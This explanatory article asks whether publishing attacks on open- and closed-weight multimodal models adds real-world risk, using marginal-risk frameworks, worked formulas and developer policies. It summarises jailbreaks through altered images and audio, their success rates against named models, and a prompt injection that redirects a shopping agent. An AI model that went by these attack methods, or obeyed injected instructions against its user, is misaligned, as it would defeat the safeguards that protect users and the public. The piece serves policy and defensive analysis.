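# Publishing attacks on open-weight and closed-weight multimodal models: does it change real-world risk?

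## Attacks on multimodal models and what it means to publish one

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes or produces more than text, such as images, audio or video. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs, assistants that hold spoken conversations and programs that draw pictures from descriptions all run on multimodal models. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and often add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. All of these measures are called safeguards.

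Researchers in universities and companies look for inputs that defeat the safeguards on multimodal models, and many publish what they find. Publication can help developers repair their models and help customers and regulators judge them, but it can also help people who want to misuse them. Researchers often reply that the models are open to anyone and the weaknesses are easy to find, so a paper adds little risk. The strength of that argument depends on who controls the model, who the attack is aimed at and how much the researchers release.

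### Open and closed weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training sets. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or Google's Gemma 3, lets anyone download these numbers. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, keeps them and lets people use the model only through its own service. The choice decides who controls the model after release:

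| | Open-weight model | Closed-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Anyone with suitable hardware | The developer; users send requests to its service |
| Who can alter it | Anyone, including by training the refusals away | The developer, which may offer customers limited customisation |
| Who can monitor its use | Whoever runs a given copy | The developer, which can also close accounts |
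| Who can fix it | The developer can release a better version, but old copies keep working | The developer, for all users at once |
| Who can withdraw it | Nobody, once copies have spread | The developer |

Some cases fall between open and closed. A company can host an open-weight model and filter and monitor its customers' use, while other people run the same model at home with no filter.

Open and closed models also differ in their safeguards. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for multimodal models, found no sign of working safety filters in any of the open-source models it covered. Commercial models either refused in text or sat behind a service that blocked the request. These blocks are part of the service around the model, so they would not be included if the developer released the weights.

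### Attacks by the user and attacks on the user

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and types, uploads or says something that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model will read, and the model follows them against the user's interests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives web pages, emails and documents as typical hiding places. The danger is greatest with agents, models that act through tools such as a browser or a payment system. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to put 20 apples in a cart. An attacker interferes, and the agent adds 10 bananas.

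An adversarial image is one that someone has altered so that a model misreads it or drops its safeguards. A user can upload one as a jailbreak, or a stranger can plant one where another person's assistant will come across it. The important difference is who supplied the image and who bears the consequences.

Researchers use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Mao and colleagues call both kinds of attack jailbreaks. *SoK* (2026), a paper that maps prompt injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. It defines prompt injection by its mechanism, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. The two definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, a customer who gets a company's support bot to reveal its confidential instructions has carried out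 a prompt injection with no third party involved. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) groups such direct injections with jailbreaks because the commands in both come from the authenticated user. This grouping is more useful for assessing the risks of publication, so from here on "prompt injection" will mean only the hidden kind.

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections is useful because the attackers have different goals. A jailbreaker wants output from the model, such as instructions or an image, and might be able to get it from another model or a library. Someone who plants a prompt injection is after something of the victim's, such as money, data or access to an account, and can't switch to another model because the attack has to work on whichever one the victim uses.

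### How often attacks succeed

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), from the company Enkrypt AI, reports some of the most dramatic figures for images and sound. It tested seven models with 1,900 prompts covering general harmful content, child sexual exploitation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models with an attack success rate of 0% on text complied more than 75% of the time when the same kind of request arrived as an altered image or recording.

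Success rates varied by model, topic and type of input. On the weapons topics, altered images succeeded up to 89% of the time against Llama 4 models, but at most 24% of the time against GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V. Altered audio reached 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% on the audio version of GPT-4o. On general harmful content, the best image attack reached 40.8%, and most of the audio attacks stayed under 10%. The 0% and 74% figures for "GPT-4o" come from two different versions of the model, one tested with text and images and the other with audio, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of sound.

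Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, set a harder test. An answer counted as a success only if it was harmful, did what the request asked and went into enough detail. They tried eight attacks that need no access to a model's internals on five closed and five open models, all with image inputs. The most effective attack on each model succeeded 15.3% of the time against GPT-5, 14.3% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the open models the corresponding figures ran from about 38% to 55%. Two of the closed models were clearly harder to attack than any open one, but the other three fell in the same range as the open ones, so closed weights alone do not seem to buy much resistance. (These are models from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.)

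Jia and colleagues ran no text-only comparison, and studies that ran a careful one give a more mixed picture than *Beyond Text*. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, reused 363 scenarios that experienced testers had written for an earlier study. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image, both using the same attack strategy. Human raters judged the answers of four models in English and Mexican Spanish. Text-only attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time and attacks with images 24.4%, with no credible overall difference. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, compared their original text prompts with versions that had been further altered, which probably explains part of their larger gap.

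*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third design, which varies the parts of an attack separately. It gave 16 models the same instructions either typed or shown inside an image. The typed version succeeded more often (50.7% against 40.6%), and misread images explain only a little of the difference. Adding a picture with forged-looking context, such as an authorisation document, raised success by 13 points over no image. Other relevant pictures raised it by 8 to 10 points, and blank or random ones by about 2 at most. Changes of wording moved the results by more than 40 points. Images and audio are therefore a serious weak spot in particular models and on particular topics, but the evidence does not show that they are weaker than text in general.

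### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a study counts as successful, under that study's own test. The word "attempts" hides a good deal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that these rates usually count goals met, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. One well-known study drew 392 answers to each harmful request and scored only the most promising one. If a single try has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

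1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

The same weakness can thus be reported as a 1% or a 98% success rate. Simply repeating a request can even work about as well as a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues put unmodified requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judging system.

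Studies also define success differently. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 13% of the time if only full compliance counts, and 49% if partial but usable answers count as well. Ford and colleagues counted any answer that a rater placed above the lowest of five levels of harm. Their 26% success rate is not directly comparable with the 15% that Jia and colleagues report for GPT-5.

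Another AI model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and it makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected reported rate is tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates can still be 46% and 60% if the judge's mix of missed successes and wrongly passed failures differs between the models. *MMJailBench* used GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 was also one of the 16 models tested, and it came out safest by a wide margin, with a reported rate of 2.2%. That result may well be fair, but it would be more convincing from a different judge.

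The test requests can also be flawed. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activity, they judged that only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was meant to test. Some harmful requests also succeed without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with and without attacks, using text only. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% on plain requests to 18.7% under attack, so the attacks added about 7.6 percentage points.

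Even a perfectly measured attack success rate measures only how often safeguards fail in a test, not whether the model's answers were correct, whether a reader could have found them elsewhere, or whether anyone would act on them.

### Levels of publication

"Publishing an attack" can mean at least five things. Researchers can announce that a weakness exists, for example that a certain model often fails on altered audio. They can describe the general method, from which a skilled reader could rebuild the attack with some work. They can release code, which removes nearly all of that work. They can release working images, recordings or prompts, which take no skill to use. Or they can print the harmful outputs, which readers can then get without using the model.

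The order only roughly reflects increasing danger. A developer can block a known input, but code may keep producing new ones. A harmful output may be trivial or catastrophic, depending on its subject.

The MLCommons benchmark shows how finely researchers can divide these levels. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, published an overall grade for each model, success rates for broad categories of attack, and its scoring rules. It reserves the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks for authorised auditors and researchers. Maple and colleagues propose testing whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They treat every release as irreversible, since nobody can recall a published result.

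All the attacks in the benchmark came from existing work, including published papers, but MLCommons still declined to name them. One reason was the risk of misuse, and another was that developers who know the test prompts can train their models to pass them without making the models any safer.

### The argument from accessibility

The case for publishing freely runs roughly as follows. Anyone can already reach and test these models, so publishing an attack on them adds little risk. Call this the argument from accessibility. Spelled out, it draws on five premises:

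1. Attackers can find the weakness themselves.
2. The technique is already public.
3. What the attack unlocks is available elsewhere.
4. Developers will fix what they learn of.
5. Defenders gain more from publication than attackers do.

Papers rarely state all five. A compact recent example is *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, an August 2026 paper by Cui, Pang and colleagues at Alibaba and Zhejiang Gongshang University. They trained an AI model to attack other models with combinations of images and text, and report success rates of around 80% against three closed models. Training used only one of the three, GPT-4o, so the results on the other two show transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed on. The code is public.

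In their ethics statement, the researchers grant that someone could misuse the trained attacker, but they hold that its value for defence outweighs the "marginal incremental risk, since the underlying attack primitives build on already-published methods". The quoted words rest on premise 2, and the weighing of defence against risk is premise 5. The researchers also say they share their findings with the affected developers so that they can address the weaknesses before the work spreads widely, which relies on premise 4. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the developer first and publish after an agreed time or a fix. The statement doesn't include premise 1, but *Beyond Text*, by Kumar and colleagues, says that adversaries probably know of the weaknesses already. Neither paper argues for premise 3.

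The first two premises concern what attackers know, and the third concerns what they can do with that knowledge. If the third were true of some jailbreak, the attack would add little even if it were entirely new. The third premise applies much less to prompt injection, where the attack gives access to a particular person's data or money. The fourth assumes that the developer can deliver a fix to the people using the model. The fifth is a comparison, so it could hold even if attackers gain a good deal, as long as defenders gain more.

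## Marginal risk: definition, calculation and a worked example

Researchers who argue from accessibility accept that someone may misuse their attack, but claim that people would do nearly as much harm if the paper did not exist. The marginal risk of an action, such as publishing a paper, is the expected harm with the action minus the expected harm without it.

Marginal risk entered AI policy through a debate about releasing models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can public websites. Its accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that it makes anyone more dangerous. NTIA,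 the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, organised its July 2024 report on open weights around marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as one way for policymakers to assess open models.

### The six steps, applied to an image-based attack

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. The same steps work for a published attack. Suppose a researcher finds that certain altered images get a closed chatbot to write convincing scam emails, and wants to know how much risk a paper about this would add.

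The researcher starts with a threat model, which names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who might try. Their resources matter because a paper helps some people much more than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of actor. Ordinary users, the lowest tier, depend on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Above them are skilled developers, then professional teams, then actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Scammers in the lower tiers probably gain most from a paper, since the others have a better chance of finding the weakness themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with ordinary users. A team could package a difficult published attack in the same way.

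The second step is to assess the existing risk, meaning the misuse that happens without the paper. Scammers already write emails by hand, and they can use open-weight models or jailbreaks already in circulation. The third step is to assess existing defences, which include much more than the chatbot's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Even a jailbreak that works every time might therefore produce few extra victims.

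The fourth step asks for evidence of marginal risk. A high attack success rate is not enough. Better evidence would show that scammers with the attack defraud more people than scammers without it, and that they learned of it from the paper. That is a lot to ask, and few studies of any kind of AI misuse come close. When Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of misuse of open models against their six steps, six were incomplete. (They did not conclude that the studies were wrong, only that none of the six could establish a marginal risk alone.)

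The researcher then considers how easily defenders could respond. The chatbot's developer can add a filter or train the model to resist the altered images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to train a model against a failure, developers need specific examples of it, so details of an attack also help defenders. Attackers can respond with new variants. The researcher states this uncertainty in the sixth step, along with uncertainty about whether scammers read research papers.

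The answers depend heavily on the type of harm. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, even though people were making such images with Photoshop long before generative AI and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Anyone could use a model that someone else had adapted to depict a particular person, the software could run on a phone or laptop, and there were documented victims. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They made that judgement in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

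### What the framework leaves out

The largest omission is the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the marginal risk, and that it ignores what is lost by not releasing one. For an attack paper, the missing benefits include better safeguards on other models and better information for customers. A paper that leads several companies to repair their models could justify a larger marginal risk than one that teaches defenders nothing, for which even a small risk could be too high.

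Kapoor and colleagues name two other limits. The framework covers only known types of misuse, and it can't make the relevant people coordinate, even where it shows that they should. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework defines the steps of an evaluation but no exact criteria. Two careful people could therefore complete all six steps and still disagree about whether to publish.

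The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive model releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable compared with the last. The same could happen with attack papers. If each of 20 papers raised total harm by 3% (an invented figure), together they would raise it by about 81%, although each researcher could truthfully call their own contribution small. NTIA makes the related point that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

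### Three quantities that people confuse

People discussing marginal risk often confuse what releasing a model adds, what a jailbreak adds for someone who has it, and what publishing the jailbreak adds to attackers' knowledge.

Kapoor and colleagues were concerned with the release of models, as was NTIA. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. It concedes that the evidence for all three conditions may arrive only after a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the extra risk of open models over closed ones among its uncertainties, and Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline.

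What a jailbreak adds for someone who has it is the capability gain, also called uplift. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic about filters against universal jailbreaks, includes a simple model of it. A misuser has to complete a series of steps, such as those of a scientific procedure, and one failure ruins the project. With an unrestricted model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the filters in place, the misuser gets equally good help 60% of the time and partial help, with a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. The average chance per step is then

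0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the project is about 8% with the unrestricted model (0.95⁵⁰) and about 2 in a million with the filters (0.77⁵⁰). The paper puts the reduction at five orders of magnitude and stresses that the calculation is only illustrative. A universal jailbreak that fully defeated the filters would undo the entire reduction. But the result depends heavily on the number of steps. Over 10 steps, the same assumptions give about 60% and 7%, so the jailbreak would multiply the misuser's chances by about eight instead of tens of thousands.

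Neither of these quantities measures what a paper adds to attackers' knowledge, which depends on how many more people obtain the attack because of the paper and how much effort it saves them. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use personas, reproduces a jailbreak on the grounds that jailbreaks already circulate freely in jailbreaking communities, so the paper would do more to give security researchers new ideas than to spread the technique. *ADVERSA* (2026) names the general strategies behind its attacks, which earlier papers had described, but withholds the exact wording because that could give attackers "operational uplift".

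One of the three quantities can easily be large while another is small. If every would-be misuser already has a powerful jailbreak, its capability gain is large but publishing it adds nothing. If a secret jailbreak produces only what a search engine would, publishing it spreads knowledge of it but does little harm. Releasing a capable open-weight model can also make a jailbreak on a closed model less valuable, because misusers can use the open model instead.

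The argument from accessibility is weakest when it treats access to a model as the ability to attack it. Anyone can open an account with a popular chatbot, but that does not mean anyone can find the altered image that defeats its safeguards. Access makes independent discovery possible but does not show how often it happens.

### A formula for the harm from an attack

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

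expected harm = N × s × m × h

Here N is the number of would-be misusers, s is the share of them who obtain the attack, and m is the number of months it keeps working. The last term, h, is the extra harm per misuser-month, which means the harm that one person does in a month with the attack beyond what they would have done with other tools. The marginal risk of publishing is the difference between two such products, one for publication and one for whatever the researcher would otherwise have done. If publication changes neither N nor h, then

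marginal risk = N × h × (s₁m₁ − s₀m₀),

where s₁ and m₁ are the values with publication and s₀ and m₀ are the values without it.

Most of the argument from accessibility can be restated as claims about these terms. If attackers can find the weakness themselves, or the technique is already public, s₁ is hardly larger than s₀. If the same help is available elsewhere, h is close to zero. If developers fix the weaknesses they learn about, m₁ is short. The formula only partly captures the claim that defenders gain more than attackers, because it counts only the benefit of fixing this attack.

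The closest published relative of this formula appears in the work of Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They wanted to help developers decide whether the safeguards on a closed model are good enough. In their model, the risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts to cause some large-scale harm and D is the expected damage per success. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how much time misusers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The risk that an AI assistant adds is R with the assistant minus R without it. Safeguards reduce this difference by making misusers spend time on getting around them, and a published jailbreak would give that time back.

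Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit because people needed time to complete their projects, so a developer who responded within one month would have acted in time. The four-term formula has no such delay and counts every month as equally harmful. It may therefore overstate the harm in the first weeks of a slow project, such as building a weapon, though probably not for misuse that takes an afternoon. The formula is also cruder than Clymer and colleagues' own version, which they call "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

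### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 people would misuse a jailbreak of a closed model if they had it. Without a paper, 30% of them find it or hear of it anyway, and with a paper, 50% obtain it. The jailbreak works for 12 months, until a new model replaces the old one, unless the developer fixes the weakness first. A fix takes two months and works completely.

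| What happens | Share who obtain it | Months it works | Misuser-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher tells nobody | 30% | 12 | 200 × 0.3 × 12 = 720 |
| The researcher publishes, and the developer fixes it | 50% | 2 | 200 × 0.5 × 2 = 200 |
| The researcher publishes, and the developer never fixes it | 50% | 12 | 200 × 0.5 × 12 = 1,200 |
| The researcher reports it privately, and the developer fixes it | 30% | 2 | 200 × 0.3 × 2 = 120 |

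Multiplying misuser-months by h, the extra damage done per misuser-month, gives the harm. If h were $1,000, the four outcomes would cost $720,000, $200,000, $1.2 million and $120,000.

Compared with silence, publication followed by a quick fix prevents 520 misuser-months. Publication without a fix adds 480. Somewhere between the two is a fix time at which publication and silence do equal harm:

200 × 0.5 × m = 720, so m = 7.2 months.

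Publishing does less harm than silence if the developer needs less than 7.2 months, and more harm if it needs longer. In general, the break-even time is m₀ × s₀/s₁, so it is longer when more attackers would have found the jailbreak unaided. It would be 10.8 months with an unaided share of 45%, but only 1.2 months with a share of 5%, and few developers could be relied on to meet that deadline.

With a two-month fix in either case, publication leads to 200 misuser-months and a private report leads to 120, so publishing adds 80 compared with reporting privately. Compared with silence, the same publication and fix prevent 520. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical alternatives as well as the status quo, and people dispute which baseline is right. But a researcher who could easily have emailed the developer has a weak case for comparing publication only with silence.

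In this example, the ease of finding the jailbreak is mainly a reason to tell the developer. Silence leads to so much misuse because 30% find the jailbreak unaided, and a private report limits their misuse just as well as a paper does. Publishing also adds less misuse when the jailbreak is easier to find. If 49% would have obtained it anyway, publishing would add only 4 misuser-months to the 196 that follow a private report.

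A private report loses its advantage if the developer ignores it. Publishing and reporting privately do equal harm when 0.5 × m₁ = 0.3 × m₀, so to break even, publication must cut the fix time to 60% of what it would be after a private report. If a developer would take six months to fix a privately reported flaw but three months to fix a published one, publishing does less harm (300 misuser-months against 360). Coordinated disclosure aims to keep misusers few, as a private report does, and still get the faster fix that publication can prompt.

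None of this helps much if the developer can't get a fix to the model's users, as with old copies of open-weight models. A private report would then leave the total at 720 misuser-months, and publication would raise it to 1,200. Whether the extra 480 matter depends on h, which may be close to zero if misusers can remove the model's safeguards without the attack.

### Which terms researchers can measure

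The number of misusers and the harm each one does are the hardest terms to estimate, but both cancel out of the break-even time. Whether publication increases or reduces harm therefore depends only on the shares and the months, for which there is at least some evidence, although the size of the change depends on all four terms.

This cancellation assumes that publication affects neither N nor h, which may be wrong. A widely shared paper could attract people who had never thought of misusing the model. People who get an attack only because of a paper are also likely to be less skilled than those who found it themselves, and might do less harm with it.

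How long an attack keeps working is the easiest term to measure, because researchers can repeat old attacks on updated models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many leading models now resist most of the well-known types of jailbreak it lists, though attackers keep finding new ones. These tests can underestimate how long a method lasts, because a developer may block one altered image while close variants of it keep working. Nobody can observe how long a published attack would have lasted if it had stayed secret.

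There is less evidence on s, the share of misusers who obtain an attack. Researchers have measured how often different people find the same software flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which examines the Chromium and Firefox browsers, cites earlier estimates of 1% to 9% and a later study that found higher rates. It also finds that people rediscover severe flaws more often than minor ones. These figures measure rediscovery, usually by people who report flaws, whereas s includes misusers who obtain an attack by any route, including from a friend.

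Rediscovery may also be getting easier. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could find 95 known software flaws that AI had discovered. Three inexpensive models together found 70 of them for $66. Flaws that one AI system has found may be unusually easy for another to find, and searching code is different from attacking a chatbot's safeguards. But if similar tools work on jailbreaks, the unaided share will rise, and so will the harm from not publishing.

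Data on how jailbreaks spread would measure the share more directly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to track which jailbreaks were popular during 2023 and when each went "viral", then simulated users who pick jailbreaks according to their popularity. Votes can show which jailbreaks are better known, but not how many of the voters meant any harm.

Estimates of N and h rely mostly on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues ask experts for the number of attempts, the damage per success and the chance of success without AI. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities inform experts' estimates of how much the model would help an attacker, and paid testers who try to defeat the safeguards show how long that takes. Severity scales for jailbreaks are meant to grade the capability gain without a full estimate of harm.

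Averaging h can also obscure rare disasters. A jailbreak that helps with small frauds every week could have the same expected harm as one with a tiny chance of contributing to a biological attack. When deciding what to release from the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues judged each type of content by its worst realistic outcome rather than its expected harm. They also considered whether attackers mainly lack information or physical resources. They scrutinised information about weapons especially closely because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and specialised knowledge is one of the main barriers.

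## Which baseline to measure against

Attack papers usually build on earlier ones, and some researchers, such as Cui and colleagues, give this as a reason to think that one more adds little risk. Whether they are right depends on the baseline used to measure marginal risk. Almost any single paper adds little to a world that already contains every published attack, but the same paper may be part of a large increase over a world that contains none of them.

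The debate about baselines has mostly concerned decisions to release AI models. Some of it carries over to attack papers and some doesn't.

### Baselines with and without existing AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines developers can use when deciding whether to release a model. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. They warn that a post-AI baseline makes it easy to overlook how small increases in risk add up.

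Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm from some kind of misuse stood at 100 units in 2023. Any developer may release a model that raises the harm by no more than 5% over what the available models already allow. If every release uses the full allowance, the harm grows like compound interest:

| Release | Expected harm | Increase over models already available | Increase over 2023 |
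|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 208 | 5% | 108% |

The harm more than doubles without any developer breaking the rule. If developers instead measured from 2023 and allowed a total increase of 25%, they would have to stop after the fourth release.

Stating the limit as a percentage makes the problem worse, because the allowed increase grows with the risk. In the example, the 5% allowance grows from 5 units at the first release to nearly 8 at the tenth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually favours marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

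A pre-AI baseline has problems too. As it ages, comparisons with it include harm that a developer can no longer prevent. A new model that is no more useful to criminals than existing free models would still fail a test against a 2023 baseline, although withholding it would protect nobody. The baseline is also hard to estimate. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS compared government guidance with company policy. It objected to a threshold that Anthropic had tentatively set relative to misuse without AI, because the level of such misuse could fluctuate and is highly uncertain. IAPS preferred an absolute limit on risk, but absolute risk is harder to estimate than a difference, especially for catastrophes that have never happened.

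### How companies compare themselves with competitors

With a post-AI baseline, a developer can point to its rivals' models to justify its own. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied this practice for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published policies for managing severe risks from their models. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

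The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share evidence of this. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

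Meta's February 2025 policy rates a model "critical" only if some catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If that test is taken literally, two equally dangerous models could both avoid the rating, because the scenario could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

Anthropic has used several baselines. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) let the company's risk ratings fall if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but it kept other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". A revision in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

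Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, starts from the total risk that all developers create, which no single company can control. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

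The same policy defines one danger threshold, for new chemical and biological weapons, relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic can therefore use an old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a current one to help decide whether to release it anyway. That seems better than using a current baseline for both, because Anthropic at least still records the danger.

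The extra approval also addresses a conflict of interest. Williams and Freund (2026, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*) think that if Anthropic had kept its earlier promise to pause development and then used the exception for reckless competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal increase in risk was small "even when it wasn't".

### When total risk would stay the same

Williams and colleagues accept the intuition behind these clauses, that a company's safeguards may protect nobody if a rival's dangerous model is already available. But they argue that lowering those safeguards leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if would-be misusers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

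They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist might use a famous chatbot without realising that an obscure one would be more helpful. Switching from a closed model to an open one can take hardware and technical skill. Two models with different strengths may also do more harm together than either would alone. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, the comparison with competitors is even less reassuring, because the harm tends to grow with the number of people who use an unsafe model.

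A company would also need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model from its public documents is presumably harder than judging one's own.

Even accurate comparisons could lower safety standards. One careless company could prompt several others to weaken their safeguards at once, or many small reductions in safeguards could add up without anyone noticing. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

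### The case against marginal risk, and the reply

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, rejects the use of marginal risk to justify dangerous AI development. He compares AI companies to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. He also objects that developers can make every step look smaller by taking more of them. He thinks companies should be agreeing not to impose unacceptable risks, and that asking each one only about its own contribution distracts from this.

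Krueger also argues that the world has only three to ten leading AI developers, so each one's share of the risk can't be tiny. That holds when the risks add up, but not when any one developer could cause the same disaster. Suppose each developer has an independent 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. With two developers the chance is 84%, and with three it is 93.6%, so the third adds less than 10 percentage points to a risk that is already intolerable. This weakens his arithmetic but strengthens his case for cooperation, since no company can reduce the total much by stopping alone.

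*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) takes a more moderate position. It recommends that developers and governments judge whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" by comparing it with appropriate base cases. It also recommends setting thresholds for intolerable outcomes, with input from a wide range of people and margins of safety to allow for mistakes in the estimates. The comparison then shows how much closer a new model brings the world to a threshold, and the threshold needn't move each time someone releases a more dangerous model.

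The best reply to the critics is that withholding a model does not remove anyone else's, so a developer can prevent only the harm that its own model would add. Including the harm from every other model would exaggerate what the decision can achieve. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes comparing a new AI system with the process it will replace, partly because the information needed to judge either one in absolute terms is often missing. Such comparisons are also normal outside AI. European transport regulation, for example, has a similar principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than existing ones.

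A standard of "no worse than what already exists", though, keeps total risk from rising only when the new thing replaces the old one, as when a new signalling system replaces an older one. If a company adds a second dangerous model to the market, the first is still there, so the total can rise. Published attacks rarely go away, so the standard rarely limits the total risk from them.

The reply also doesn't say how to judge a long series of decisions. Let R₀ be the risk before any releases and Rₙ the risk after n of them. If each developer measures its own release against the world just before it, the increases add up exactly to the total:

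(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀.

Using a post-AI baseline does not in itself leave any risk uncounted. The mistake is to compare each increase in risk with a tolerance and never add the increases up. For a developer deciding on one release, the relevant difference is the risk that release adds, while for a regulator writing a rule for all releases, it is the difference in risk between a world with the rule and a world without it, which may be far larger.

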